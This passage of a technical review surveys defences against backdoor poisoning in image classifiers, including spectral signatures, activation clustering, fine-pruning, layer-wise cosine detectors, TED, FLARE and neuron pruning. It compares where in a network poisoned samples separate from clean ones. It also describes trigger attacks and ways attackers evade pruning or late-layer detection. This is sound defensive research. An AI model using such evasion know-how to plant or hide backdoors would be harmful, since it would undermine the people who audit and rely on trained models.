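Tran and colleagues used a ResNet and CIFAR-10, with a coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Adding poisoned planes to the images labelled "bird" raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding poisoned cars to those labelled "cat" raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The same method failed on raw pixels, even without the random flips and shifts that would move the trigger around. A weaker measure, the overall size of each image's activations, left substantial overlap between clean and poisoned images even in the learned representation.

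The method works under weaker conditions than the proof requires. If there were 5,000 clean bird images and 500 poisoned plane images, as in the paper's plots, the published figures imply a distance of about 68 between the two groups' averages, while the inequality would require about 137.

In the main ResNet results, the removal step left at most 7 poisoned images when a class contained 500 of them, and as many as 57 when it contained 250. The 57 remained in the run with the weakest backdoor, which succeeded on 74.2% of triggered test images. In runs where the backdoor succeeded on more than 97%, at most 4 remained. Poisoned samples stood out more when the network had learned the trigger better, as the amplification argument predicts.

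Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the end of the ResNet, because using it removed the most poison on average. Their method also succeeded at many of the other later layers. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe the method as using the last hidden layer, but Tran and colleagues did not use that layer. Their results support looking late in the network, but not specifically at the last hidden layer.

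### Removing dormant units

Gu and colleagues found units that respond to a trigger but hardly at all to clean images, which suggests that deleting such units might disable a backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) run clean images through the suspect network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer. They then delete units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls by a set amount.

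The deletions have three phases. The defender first deletes units that respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so accuracy and the attack success rate stay the same. Next come units that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls. Finally, the defender starts to delete units the network uses to classify clean images, and accuracy drops. In three networks, the success rate fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's units were gone.

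Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the networks on clean data, both alone and after pruning. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | Trigger | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Noise pattern | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | Post-it note | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

"Fine-Pruning" argues that fine-tuning is weak because a unit with zero output on every clean image receives no gradient, so its weights stay as the attacker left them. This fits the result for the traffic-sign network well, but fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from the face network.

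Pruning alters the network and changes its predictions, so unlike the two clustering methods, it provides evidence of the trigger's effect. It also supports premise 2, because poisoned inputs relied on units that clean inputs hardly used. However, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can build a backdoor that does not need separate units.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers encode features sparsely, so each unit matters more. Without results for other layers, the experiment can't show that this one is best. It also isn't the last hidden layer. The speech network, for example, has two more hidden layers after it.

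### When the trigger is itself a primitive

Premise 1 is true in the sense that the same edge and colour filters process every image. But the filters' outputs can differ between poisoned and clean images, especially when the trigger is a simple pattern.

In the digit images, for example, the trigger is in a corner that is normally dark, so a few first-layer activations would be enough to pick out nearly all the poisoned samples if the defender knew which activations to check.

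A defender who doesn't know the trigger must find it among all the other differences between images. Suppose CIFAR-10 photographs vary in overall brightness, so that all 3,072 values of an image, each on a 0-to-1 scale, rise or fall together with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance in that direction is 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31. A single-pixel trigger changes three values by at most 1 each, so ‖Δ‖² from the trigger alone is at most 3. With 10% of the images poisoned, the trigger adds at most 0.27 to the variance. The top singular vector would therefore reflect differences in brightness and not reveal the trigger.

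Early layers can thus carry information about the trigger without separating images that contain it from clean ones. The remark about noise is reasonable advice for measures that weigh all activations together, but it doesn't show that early layers lack this information. Premise 1 is more plausible for a trigger such as sunglasses, whose edges and dark areas also occur in clean photographs.

### When a clean class has several reasons

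Chen and colleagues give a further argument for premise 2. Poisoned images largely resemble their source class, and a network with a successful backdoor must still distinguish that class from the target. The activations of poisoned samples should therefore stay close to those of the source class. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the poisoned samples did lie near clean 4s, 5s and 6s in the last hidden layer.

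But clean images can also receive the same label for different reasons. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) objected to spectral signatures because a class such as "mammals" might contain bears, dogs and cats. A detector could then separate one kind of mammal from the rest and flag it as poison.

Both methods did well on merged classes. Activation clustering was 99.9% accurate on the merged digits. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into "pets", added poisoned images of cars, and removed all of them. The reviewer was still not satisfied after their reply, because they had not tested unusual clean images or strongly divided classes.

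Cats and dogs each make up half of "pets", so neither resembles a small group of poisoned images. A harder case would be a class of speed-limit signs in which 5% of the clean images are very different from the rest because the signs are covered in snow. The inequality above applies to any minority, so if these images were far enough from the rest, they would receive the highest scores. The retraining check used by Chen and colleagues offers some protection. When they removed a cluster from a clean digit class and retrained, the new network still gave most of the removed images their original label, though for one digit the figure was only 57%.

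### What the last hidden layer needs to keep

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. The final classifier only needs enough information to assign an image to a class, which doesn't have to include the reason the image belongs there. Training therefore pushes the network to move a stickered stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign to the same side of the boundary, but doesn't directly push it to keep them apart. The network has to detect the sticker somewhere, but it can do so in an earlier layer and pass on only the result.

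Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the 7s, 8s and 9s in their merged class were much less well separated from each other than from the poison. They suspect this is because the network never had to tell the three digits apart. But it never had to tell poisoned samples from clean ones with the same label either. The poison may have stayed separate because the network still needed to recognise clean 4s, 5s and 6s.

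Long training can make the last hidden layer's activations for each class shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether this erases the differences between examples with the same label. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into five, one of which combined aeroplanes and dogs.

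By the usual measures, the activations collapsed into five groups. Yang and colleagues then applied t-SNE, which maps activations to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together, and clustered the activations within each group. But this recovered the ten original classes well enough to train a linear classifier with over 93% accuracy on them. Whether a defender would find such small differences may therefore depend on the method.

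The merged classes are a fair analogy for a backdoor because a poisoned class also combines two kinds of image under one label, though usually in unequal numbers. Studies suggest that a trigger can have either effect. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) shows poisoned images concentrating towards the target class's average, while *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) presents evidence that triggers weaken the collapse.

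If the network detects the trigger late and merges clean and triggered images even later, the layer that best separates them lies between those two points. It could be the last hidden layer, but the premises do not require this, and Jebreel and colleagues later found that the largest gap was not always just before the fully connected layers. The last hidden layer is guaranteed only to carry the trigger's effect on the prediction, because the final classifier receives no other input.

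## Where poisoned and clean samples separate, layer by layer

Jebreel and colleagues planted backdoors in networks and compared poisoned and clean samples at every layer. They tested six all-to-one attacks on each combination of two architectures (ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2) and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB).

| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| BadNets | A 2 by 2 square |
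| Blended | Random noise that makes up 10% of the image |
| LC | The same square, with correct labels in the training data |
| WaNet | A slight warp |
| ISSBA | A faint pattern that differs from image to image |
| IAD | A visible pattern that differs from image to image |

For each layer, the target class's centroid was computed from a tenth of its clean test images. Cosine similarity to that centroid was then measured for each clean or poisoned test image that the network assigned to the target class. The gap at a layer is the average similarity of the clean images minus that of the poisoned ones.

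The gap between clean and poisoned images grew with depth. In the second half of the network, the clean images moved towards the centroid first, and the gap shrank again as the poisoned images followed some layers later. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the largest gap the critical layer. It was in the second half of the network, but not always the layer just before the fully connected ones, which is the layer most detectors analyze. In a MobileNetV2 trained on GTSRB with the BadNets square, the two groups were already similar again by that layer.

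Their explanation is that the trigger has not yet activated the backdoor at the critical layer. If so, a stop sign with the sticker still has roughly the activations of a stop sign there, while real speed-limit signs have started to resemble each other. A stop sign without the sticker would then differ from the speed-limit signs by about as much. The critical layer may therefore be where an image's content conflicts most with its eventual label, which may not be where the sticker is easiest to detect. Plotting clean images from other classes on the same graph would show how much the trigger contributes to the difference.

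### Finding the layer without poisoned samples

A defender who has only clean images cannot measure this gap. Jebreel and colleagues use the clean images' own behaviour as a guide. Let s_l be the average similarity of clean target-class images to their centroid at layer l, in a network with L layers. The "layer of interest" is the one where this similarity rises most:

layer of interest = the l between ⌊L/2⌋ + 1 and L with the largest s_l − s_(l−1)

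The critical layer was usually the layer of interest or one of the two layers before it. The one reported exception was WaNet on GTSRB with MobileNetV2.

The following invented figures for a network with ten layers show how the rule works.

| Layer | Clean similarity | Rise from previous layer | Poisoned similarity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
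| 7 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The defender knows only the second and third columns. The largest rise is at layer 9, so that is the layer of interest. The critical layer is layer 8, one layer earlier.

To allow for this uncertainty, the detector adds up an image's similarities at the layer of interest and the two layers before it. The sum averages 0.62 + 0.70 + 0.92 = 2.24 for clean images and 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.60 for poisoned ones. The detector flags an image if its sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the cut-off is 1.99, so the detector would flag a typical poisoned image.

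The table compares this detector with activation clustering and with SCAn, which tests whether the activations of a class look like a mixture of two groups. The figures are averages over the six attacks, with ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 for GTSRB.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, poison detected | CIFAR-10, false alarms | GTSRB, poison detected | GTSRB, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.94% | 31.83% | 24.74% | 12.34% |
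| SCAn | 79.88% | 1.60% | 45.59% | 6.58% |
| Jebreel and colleagues | 98.09% | 1.34% | 100.00% | 5.92% |

On traffic signs, activation clustering detected 99% of the ISSBA samples and 44% of the IAD samples, but less than 5% of the samples from each of the other four attacks. Its problem on CIFAR-10 was false alarms, perhaps because k-means splits every class in two whether or not the class contains poison.

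The layer-wise detector also raised more false alarms than expected from its cut-off. If the sums for clean images followed a normal curve, about 0.6% would fall more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The higher figure for GTSRB may be due to the small number of clean images the defender had: 1,263 for 43 classes, or about 29 per class, compared with 100 per class for CIFAR-10.

### How much the choice of layer matters

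The detectors differ in both the layer they use and the measure they apply, so comparing them does not separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of the layer, Jebreel and colleagues ran all three detectors on two sets of activations from the same traffic-sign network, which had a BadNets backdoor.

| Detector | Poison detected, usual layer | Poison detected, selected layers | False alarms, usual layer | False alarms, selected layers |
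|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.30% | 96.32% | 8.84% | 7.67% |
| SCAn | 46.05% | 86.19% | 2.57% | 1.96% |
| Jebreel and colleagues | 1.31% | 99.99% | 4.93% | 6.23% |

The "usual layer" is the one before the fully connected layers. All three detectors improved greatly at the layers the rule selected, so activation clustering had failed earlier on this network mainly because of the layer where it was applied.

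At the usual layer, the cosine detector flagged 4.93% of the clean images and 1.31% of the poisoned ones, so poisoned images were less likely than genuine target-class images to lie far from the centroid. By this measure, the network had moved the poisoned images well inside the range of the clean ones.

On CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues also applied their detector separately to each layer of a ResNet-18. They count its first convolution, its eight residual blocks and its final classifier as ten layers, so layer 9 is the last hidden one. The table gives the share of poisoned samples detected.

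| Layer | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 19.32% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 34.03% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 6.44% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 30.49% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 61.09% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 78.65% |
| 7 | 68.82% | 88.81% |
| 8 | 98.08% | 99.65% |
| 9 | 59.82% | 99.10% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 2.36% |

False alarms stayed below 2.3% at every layer. Layer 8, just before the last hidden layer, separated poisoned from clean samples best for both attacks. Its advantage over the last hidden layer, the traditional choice, is large for WaNet but negligible for IAD. The advice to look late in the network is nearly right here and fails badly only at layer 10, which produces the class scores. All the test images received the same predicted class, so we would expect their scores to be similar.

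Poisoned samples can also start to separate much earlier. With IAD, detection at layer 2 caught a third of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1.38%. The visible pattern may have changed enough activations at that layer for a whole-layer measure to detect it, while the warp did not.

The full detector, which combines layers 7, 8 and 9, found 91.04% of the WaNet samples. Layer 8 alone found more, because layers 7 and 9 weakened the combined result, but a defender could not have chosen layer 8 in advance.

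The cosine detector worked about equally well when Jebreel and colleagues poisoned 1% or 10% of the training data. With the BadNets square on CIFAR-10, it detected over 99% of poisoned samples at every rate they tried. The spectral signatures method depends much more on this rate because it looks for a direction of unusual variance within the training data. The cosine detector compares each new image with clean ones, so the poisoning rate affects it only by changing how well the network learns the backdoor.

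### Following an image's neighbours

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present a detector called TED in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. It tracks which images lie near a suspect image as that image passes through the layers, instead of looking for one distance measure that would separate clean and poisoned images in every network. They argue that clean images become increasingly surrounded by images of their own class. Poisoned images start near their source class and move towards the target class in later layers.

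The detector needs a small set of clean validation images with known labels. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, describe the calculation before they modify it. Suppose the network assigns image x to class c. At layer l, the detector sorts the validation images by their distance from x and finds the first one that belongs to c:

R_l(x) = the smallest k for which the k-th nearest image has label c

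If the network labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit", and the sign's nearest neighbours at some layer are three stop signs followed by a speed-limit sign, its rank at that layer is 4. A clean speed-limit sign might have ranks of 3, 1, 1 and 1 at four successive layers, while the stickered sign has 4, 9, 6 and 1. Both end at rank 1, but the stickered sign has the higher rank at each of the first three layers.

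The detector then learns what normal rank sequences look like by computing the principal components of the clean images' sequences. It uses the leading components to rebuild each suspect image's sequence R(x) as R̂(x), and flags the image when the squared error ‖R(x) − R̂(x)‖² is too large.

Unlike raw distances, ranks don't depend on the scale of a layer's activations, but they discard the distance itself, which can hide a poisoned image. Suppose the activations of three validation images from the target class lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and those of another class at −10, −9 and −8. A poisoned image at 30 is far from both classes, but its nearest neighbour is a target-class image, 28 units away, so it receives a perfect rank of 1.

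### Overlap, drift and reconvergence

Le and colleagues added a test for such cases. They model the clean activations of each class as lying on a curved surface enclosed in a tube. An image outside the tube gets the worst possible rank, which equals the number of validation images. They set the tube's radius at a layer from the largest distance between any two of the suspect image's nearest clean neighbours within each class. With five validation images per class, the default setting uses the nearest three.

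With three images per class, as on the line above, the method uses the nearest two, so the radius is 1. The poisoned image is 28 units from its nearest target-class neighbour, so it lies outside the tube and its rank changes from 1 to 6.

Their motivation was a set of pictures of one all-to-one attack, called Trojan, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used UMAP, which makes two-dimensional maps much like those of t-SNE, on four layers in order of depth:

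1. Poisoned and clean samples overlapped inside the tube.
2. Some poisoned samples began to drift out of it, but their ranks still fluctuated too much to identify them.
3. Most poisoned samples were outside the tube, although many still had the best possible rank.
4. The two groups came together again.

Le and colleagues call the last step reconvergence. It resembles the cosine similarity results of Jebreel and colleagues, in which the gap opened and then closed near the output. But the pictures come from one attack on one network, and a two-dimensional map can distort the distances between groups.

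The detection scores on CIFAR-10 in the table provide broader evidence. They are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Attack | TED, 20 clean images per class | TED++, 20 per class | TED, 5 per class | TED++, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
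| Trojan | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.942 |
| WaNet | 0.866 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| Average of nine attacks | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.967 |

Adding the tube greatly improved detection for Trojan, which supports the claim that its poisoned samples leave the region of clean activations at some layers. The scores are not evidence that the poisoned and clean samples meet again at the end, because the detector combines ranks from every layer and would work either way.

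The tube helped less consistently against warps. With five images per class, the original TED did better on WaNet than the tube version did, and better than it had itself done with twenty. More clean images should not make the detector worse, so small differences in these scores probably reflect chance. On GTSRB, with 20 images per class, the two versions scored 0.925 and 0.920 on WaNet. Jebreel and colleagues also report smaller gaps for WaNet than for their other attacks. A warp leaves an image with ordinary edges in slightly unusual places, so its activations may never differ much from those of clean images.

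### All-to-all attacks and FLARE

The six attacks that Jebreel and colleagues tested each map every triggered image to one class. Hou and colleagues also studied other label mappings, again with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They drew 2,000 images at random from training data with a poisoning rate of 10% and used t-SNE to plot the images' activations at different layers.

Hou and colleagues found that with the BadNets trigger and an all-to-all mapping, poisoned and clean images separated clearly in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but the separation faded in deeper layers. With random target labels, the separation was also clear in the shallow and middle layers, but they do not report that it faded in deeper ones. With WaNet and an all-to-all mapping, they saw no separation in most layers. They conclude that no single layer separates the two groups across all attacks.

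Their detector, FLARE, therefore combines all the layers, using the most unusual activation in each feature map, as described earlier. To score an activation a, it takes the height of a normal curve with the map's usual mean μ and variance σ², which the network's normalisation layers store:

p(a) = exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

For each feature map, the method keeps the smallest normal density over all positions, r = min p(a). If μ is 0 and σ is 1, an activation of 0 gives a density of about 0.4, 3 and −3 both give about 0.004, and 8 gives practically zero.

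Moving from 3 to 8 changes the formula's result by only 0.004, so FLARE barely distinguishes an unusual activation from an extremely unusual one. In a clean image, a large early map will often contain a 3 somewhere, which would make this statistic less sensitive there than in a small, deep map. Dividing by √(2πσ²) also gives larger numbers to maps that vary little, so the formula does not quite put the maps on the same scale, which is what Hou and colleagues intended it to do.

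The rest of the method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data, then collect the smallest height from every map in every hidden layer for each training image.
2. Shorten this list with UMAP.
3. Build a tree of clusters. Groups that are close together at a low density split into smaller groups as the required density rises.
4. Check whether the larger group holds together over a wide enough range of densities. If it doesn't, discard the last remaining layer and return to step 2.
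5. Split the data into two clusters and flag the one that holds together over the wider range.

Density here is one divided by distance. A cluster that appears at a density of 0.5 and splits at 2.5 has a stability of 2, while one that appears at the same density but splits at 0.9 has a stability of 0.4. Hou and colleagues expect poisoned samples to form the more stable cluster because they all contain the same trigger.

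Discarding late layers helps FLARE because it divides the whole dataset at once, and clean images of different classes form separate clusters in those layers. In one test, keeping the late layers raised false alarms from 0% to 20.15%. Poisoned and clean images may still differ in the last layers, but the differences between classes make this harder to detect.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with the share of poison detected first and the false alarms second.

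| Label mapping | Attack | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | BadNets | 99.54%, 0.00% | 100.00%, 0.00% |
| All-to-one | WaNet | 90.36%, 0.00% | 98.14%, 0.00% |
| All-to-all | BadNets | 0.04%, 10.02% | 100.00%, 0.00% |
| All-to-all | WaNet | 0.00%, 9.96% | 95.76%, 0.00% |
| Untargeted | BadNets | 0.66%, 9.94% | 100.00%, 0.00% |
| Untargeted | WaNet | 0.30%, 9.90% | 80.52%, 0.10% |

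FLARE performed worst on the untargeted WaNet attack. It detected over 95% of the poisoned samples in each of the other 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, and at least 93% in each attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

FLARE detected almost all the poisoned samples in the all-to-all WaNet attack, even though t-SNE plots showed no separation between them and clean samples at most layers. Two groups can therefore look mixed in a t-SNE plot and still differ. FLARE used extreme values instead of whole layers and also combined many layers, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

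The results for activation clustering are harder to interpret. Under the all-to-all attacks, it flagged about 10% of the clean images and almost none of the poisoned ones. Flagging images at random at the same rate would have caught about 10% of the poisoned ones. The method may have separated the two groups and then flagged the wrong cluster, or it may have flagged unusual clean images and grouped the poisoned ones with typical clean images. Its low score is consistent with the groups merging in the last hidden layer but does not prove that they do.

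In the all-to-one setting, activation clustering detected every Blended sample in the CIFAR-10 test by Jebreel and colleagues, who used a 5% poisoning rate, but none in the test by Hou and colleagues, who used 10%. At 10%, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned training images, about as many as there are clean images in the target class, so a rule that treats the smaller cluster as poison could easily choose the clean one. A detector's score therefore depends on how it picks the poisoned cluster as well as on how well the layer separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

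### Whether neural collapse explains reconvergence

In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in classifiers that keep training after they fit nearly all their training labels. Each class shrinks, as mentioned earlier, and the class averages move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between each pair. With K classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.

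This could explain why poisoned and clean samples come back together. If all the images labelled "speed limit" converge towards one point, the stickered stop signs among them should too. This is an inference that Jebreel, Le and Hou and their colleagues did not test.

To hide the poison, the network has to reduce the difference between the poisoned and clean groups faster than the variation within the clean group. Shrinking both in proportion would not be enough. Suppose a poisoned group is 10 units from the clean average and the clean images have a standard deviation of 2. If everything shrinks to a tenth of its size, the distance is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The poisoned group is still five standard deviations away, so a cut-off measured in standard deviations would still detect it. The tube in TED++ would also still work, because its radius would shrink along with the distances.

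The traffic-sign network seems to have done this, since so few of its poisoned samples fell outside the clean range at the usual layer. But the cause could be simpler than collapse. Once the network has detected the trigger, it might activate the same late units that it activates for a real speed-limit sign. Another possible cause is the compression that Masarczyk and colleagues found in late layers, which would more naturally explain why the gap can close before the last hidden layer.

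The different label mappings offer some support for collapse. In an all-to-all attack, each poisoned image shares a label with one class of clean images, so collapse would draw it towards that class. In an untargeted attack, the poisoned images have no common class to merge with. This fits the plots, where separation faded for all-to-all BadNets but apparently not for the untargeted version, although Hou and colleagues judged those plots by eye.

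Other results suggest that collapse does not always hide poison. In both papers, activation clustering still detected over 99% of poisoned samples from the all-to-one BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also recovered the original classes from a network whose merged classes had collapsed by the usual measures.

To test whether neural collapse is responsible, one could measure the distance between poisoned and clean samples at several stages of training and divide it by the spread of the clean samples. If it is, this ratio should keep falling in the last hidden layer after the network has fitted its training labels. If the ratio reaches its final value earlier, the cause is probably something else.

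### Why the papers point to different layers

Jebreel and colleagues found the largest gap between poisoned and clean samples in the second half of the network, while Hou and colleagues found clear separation in shallow and middle layers. The two studies made quite different comparisons.

| | Jebreel and colleagues | Le and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Cosine similarity to the target class's centroid | Rank of, and distance to, clean neighbours | t-SNE plots, then extreme activations |
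| Images | Test images assigned to the target class | Test images and a few clean ones per class | Training images from all classes |
| Label mapping | All-to-one | One target class in the attack pictured | All-to-all and untargeted in the layer comparison |
| Clearest separation | Second half, sometimes before the last hidden layer | Between the early overlap and the final reconvergence | Shallow and middle layers for BadNets, few layers for all-to-all WaNet |

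Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers number the layers. Jebreel and colleagues count each residual block of the ResNet-18 as one layer, but Hou and colleagues count each convolution, and a block has two. If Hou and colleagues number the convolutions in order, their layers 6 and 10 fall in blocks that Jebreel and colleagues would call layers 4 and 6. Jebreel and colleagues start their search for the layer of interest at layer 6 of ten. A middle layer in one paper can therefore be in the second half of the network by the other paper's count.

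The rule considers only the second half of the layers, so the detector will never choose an early layer, even if separation is better there. Jebreel and colleagues also measured the first half, so this restriction did not create the late peak. The peak does depend on their measure, because cosine similarity is computed over the whole layer and can miss a patch that changes few activations. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,024 activations, raising one activation by 8 lowers the similarity to a centroid by only about 3% if the centroid is near zero at that position.

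The t-SNE plots have the opposite weakness in deep layers, where they may make poisoned and clean images look less separate than they are. They contain only about 200 poisoned images, which an all-to-all attack spreads over ten labels. If the poisoned images in each class stayed slightly apart from the clean ones, a viewer would have to find ten groups of about 20 points beside ten much larger clusters.

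The label mapping could also change what the network computes, since only an all-to-all backdoor needs the image's original class as well as the trigger. In an all-to-all network, the trigger may be easiest to isolate in early layers, before the network combines it with evidence about the class. Testing this would require training the same architecture with the same square trigger under both mappings, then measuring cosine similarity, neighbour ranks and extreme activations at every layer of both networks.

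For now, a defender has no good reason to rely on one fixed layer. Attackers can also suppress separation in the last hidden layer, as Hou and colleagues note, so finding a single cluster there does not show that the training data are clean.

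## Where the trigger changes the prediction

Layer-by-layer measurements compare activations without changing them, so they cannot show which differences affect the prediction. Suppose a trigger raises unit A in the last hidden layer by 10 and unit B by 2. The target class's score is 3 × B, with no weight on A, and on a clean stop sign the target class trails by 4 points. The trigger adds 6 points, enough to change the prediction. Unit A separates poisoned samples from clean ones much better than unit B does, but only deleting B prevents the misclassification.

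The same can be true of whole layers if Jebreel and colleagues are right that the backdoor is not yet active at the critical layer.

### What removal and steering can establish

In a plain stack of layers, the trigger's influence passes through every layer, so no single layer causes the misclassification. It is more useful to ask how many units carry that influence at each layer, and at which layer the activations start to favour the target class.

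Removing units tests whether the backdoor depends on them. If the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds, it does, but those units need not be trigger detectors. Removing an edge filter that a later detector relies on could give the same result. A negative result is harder to interpret because other units may do the same job.

Steering, the test for effect described earlier, instead shows whether adding a direction to clean activations is enough to produce the target class.

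### Pruning units that are sensitive to changes in their weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for the responsible units by altering the network instead of the image. They multiply each unit's incoming weights w by 1 + δ and its bias b by 1 + ξ, so that its output becomes

max(0, (1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b)

where h is the input from the previous layer. Both δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε. Within these limits, gradient ascent finds the changes that most increase the loss on clean images.

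Scaling a trigger unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ can activate the unit without the trigger. Suppose a clean image gives w·h = 1 and the bias is −1.2, so the unit outputs 0. With δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4, the sum becomes 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, and the unit is active.

With the same ε, backdoored ResNet-18 networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of their errors were predictions of the target class. Poisoning also gives the target class more training images than the others, but this imbalance does not seem to explain the difference, because a clean network trained on equally unbalanced data had almost the same error rate as an ordinary clean network.

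To remove the backdoor, Wu and Wang give each unit a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and choose the masks that minimise

α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean images after the worst changes)

with α = 0.2. They then delete every unit whose mask is below 0.2. The table compares the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with those of fine-pruning, which deletes units only in the last convolutional layer. Both methods used 500 clean images.

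| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Blended noise | 100.0% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| Patch with correct labels | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| Wave pattern with correct labels | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |

Adversarial neuron pruning can delete units in any layer, which may explain its advantage. But the two methods also choose units differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of depth.

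Against blended noise, the method deleted 233 of the network's 4,810 units, or about 5%. With a more thorough search for the worst changes, it deleted 296 units, but the attack success rate was still 31.34%, so which units are deleted matters as well as how many. Wu and Wang do not report which layers of the ResNet-18 the deleted units came from.

The comparison of layers uses a small network for handwritten digits, with a square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The network has two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, which is its last hidden layer.

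| Layers open to pruning | Units deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.99% | 99.34% |
| All | 8 of 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |
| Convolutional | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |

Both of the deleted convolutional units were in the second layer. The backdoor depended on them, but the network hardly used them to classify clean digits. The method deleted 150 units from the last hidden layer, which harmed clean accuracy and removed less of the backdoor. Wu and Wang conjecture that the units most closely tied to a simple trigger tend to be in shallow layers.

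The type of layer could also explain the difference. Deleting a convolutional unit removes a whole feature map, which feeds every unit in the fully connected layer. In a separate digit network with only fully connected layers, the method deleted 28% of the units (560 of 2,000), close to the 29% it deleted from the fully connected layer here. A fairer test of depth would compare layers of the same type.

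### Finding suspect units from the weights alone

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, need no images. They reason that a unit that responds to a small trigger must be very sensitive to some change in the input. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in input that caused it.

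For unit k in layer l, let F be the function from the image to the unit's output. Its Lipschitz constant has the upper bound

‖F‖_Lip ≤ ‖w_k‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_(l−1))

where w_k is the list of the unit's weights and σ(W) is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch any input. If the two earlier layers can stretch an input by factors of 2 and 3, and the unit's own factor is 1.5, its output can change by at most nine times the size of the change in the image.

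All units in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the method only has to compare each unit's own factor. For a convolutional unit, Zheng and colleagues approximate this factor by rearranging the filter into a matrix and taking the matrix's largest stretching factor. They delete each unit whose factor is more than u standard deviations above its layer's average, with u = 3 for CIFAR-10.

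To check that sensitive units respond to triggers, researchers measured how much each unit's feature map changed after adding the BadNets trigger to test images. In a ResNet-18, units with a high sensitivity bound generally changed more. In some layers, a few units changed far more than the rest, and most of these had an unusually high bound.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. Pruning also worked against the all-to-all version of BadNets, reducing the success rate from 93.89% to 1.06%.

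In any list of numbers, fewer than a tenth can be more than three standard deviations above the average. The method therefore deleted less than a tenth of each layer, so these backdoors must have depended on a fairly small share of the network's units. We cannot tell from this which layers those units were in. The method sets its threshold relative to each layer, so it does not favour any depth, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how many units they deleted from each layer.

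A high bound does not always indicate a trigger, because a useful edge filter can also have large weights. In a VGG-16, the best value of u was about 9, but that value did not work for the other architectures. When u was close to zero, the method deleted nearly every unit, and the success rate of some attacks returned to 100%. A network that no longer responds to its input may give every image the target label, so the success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

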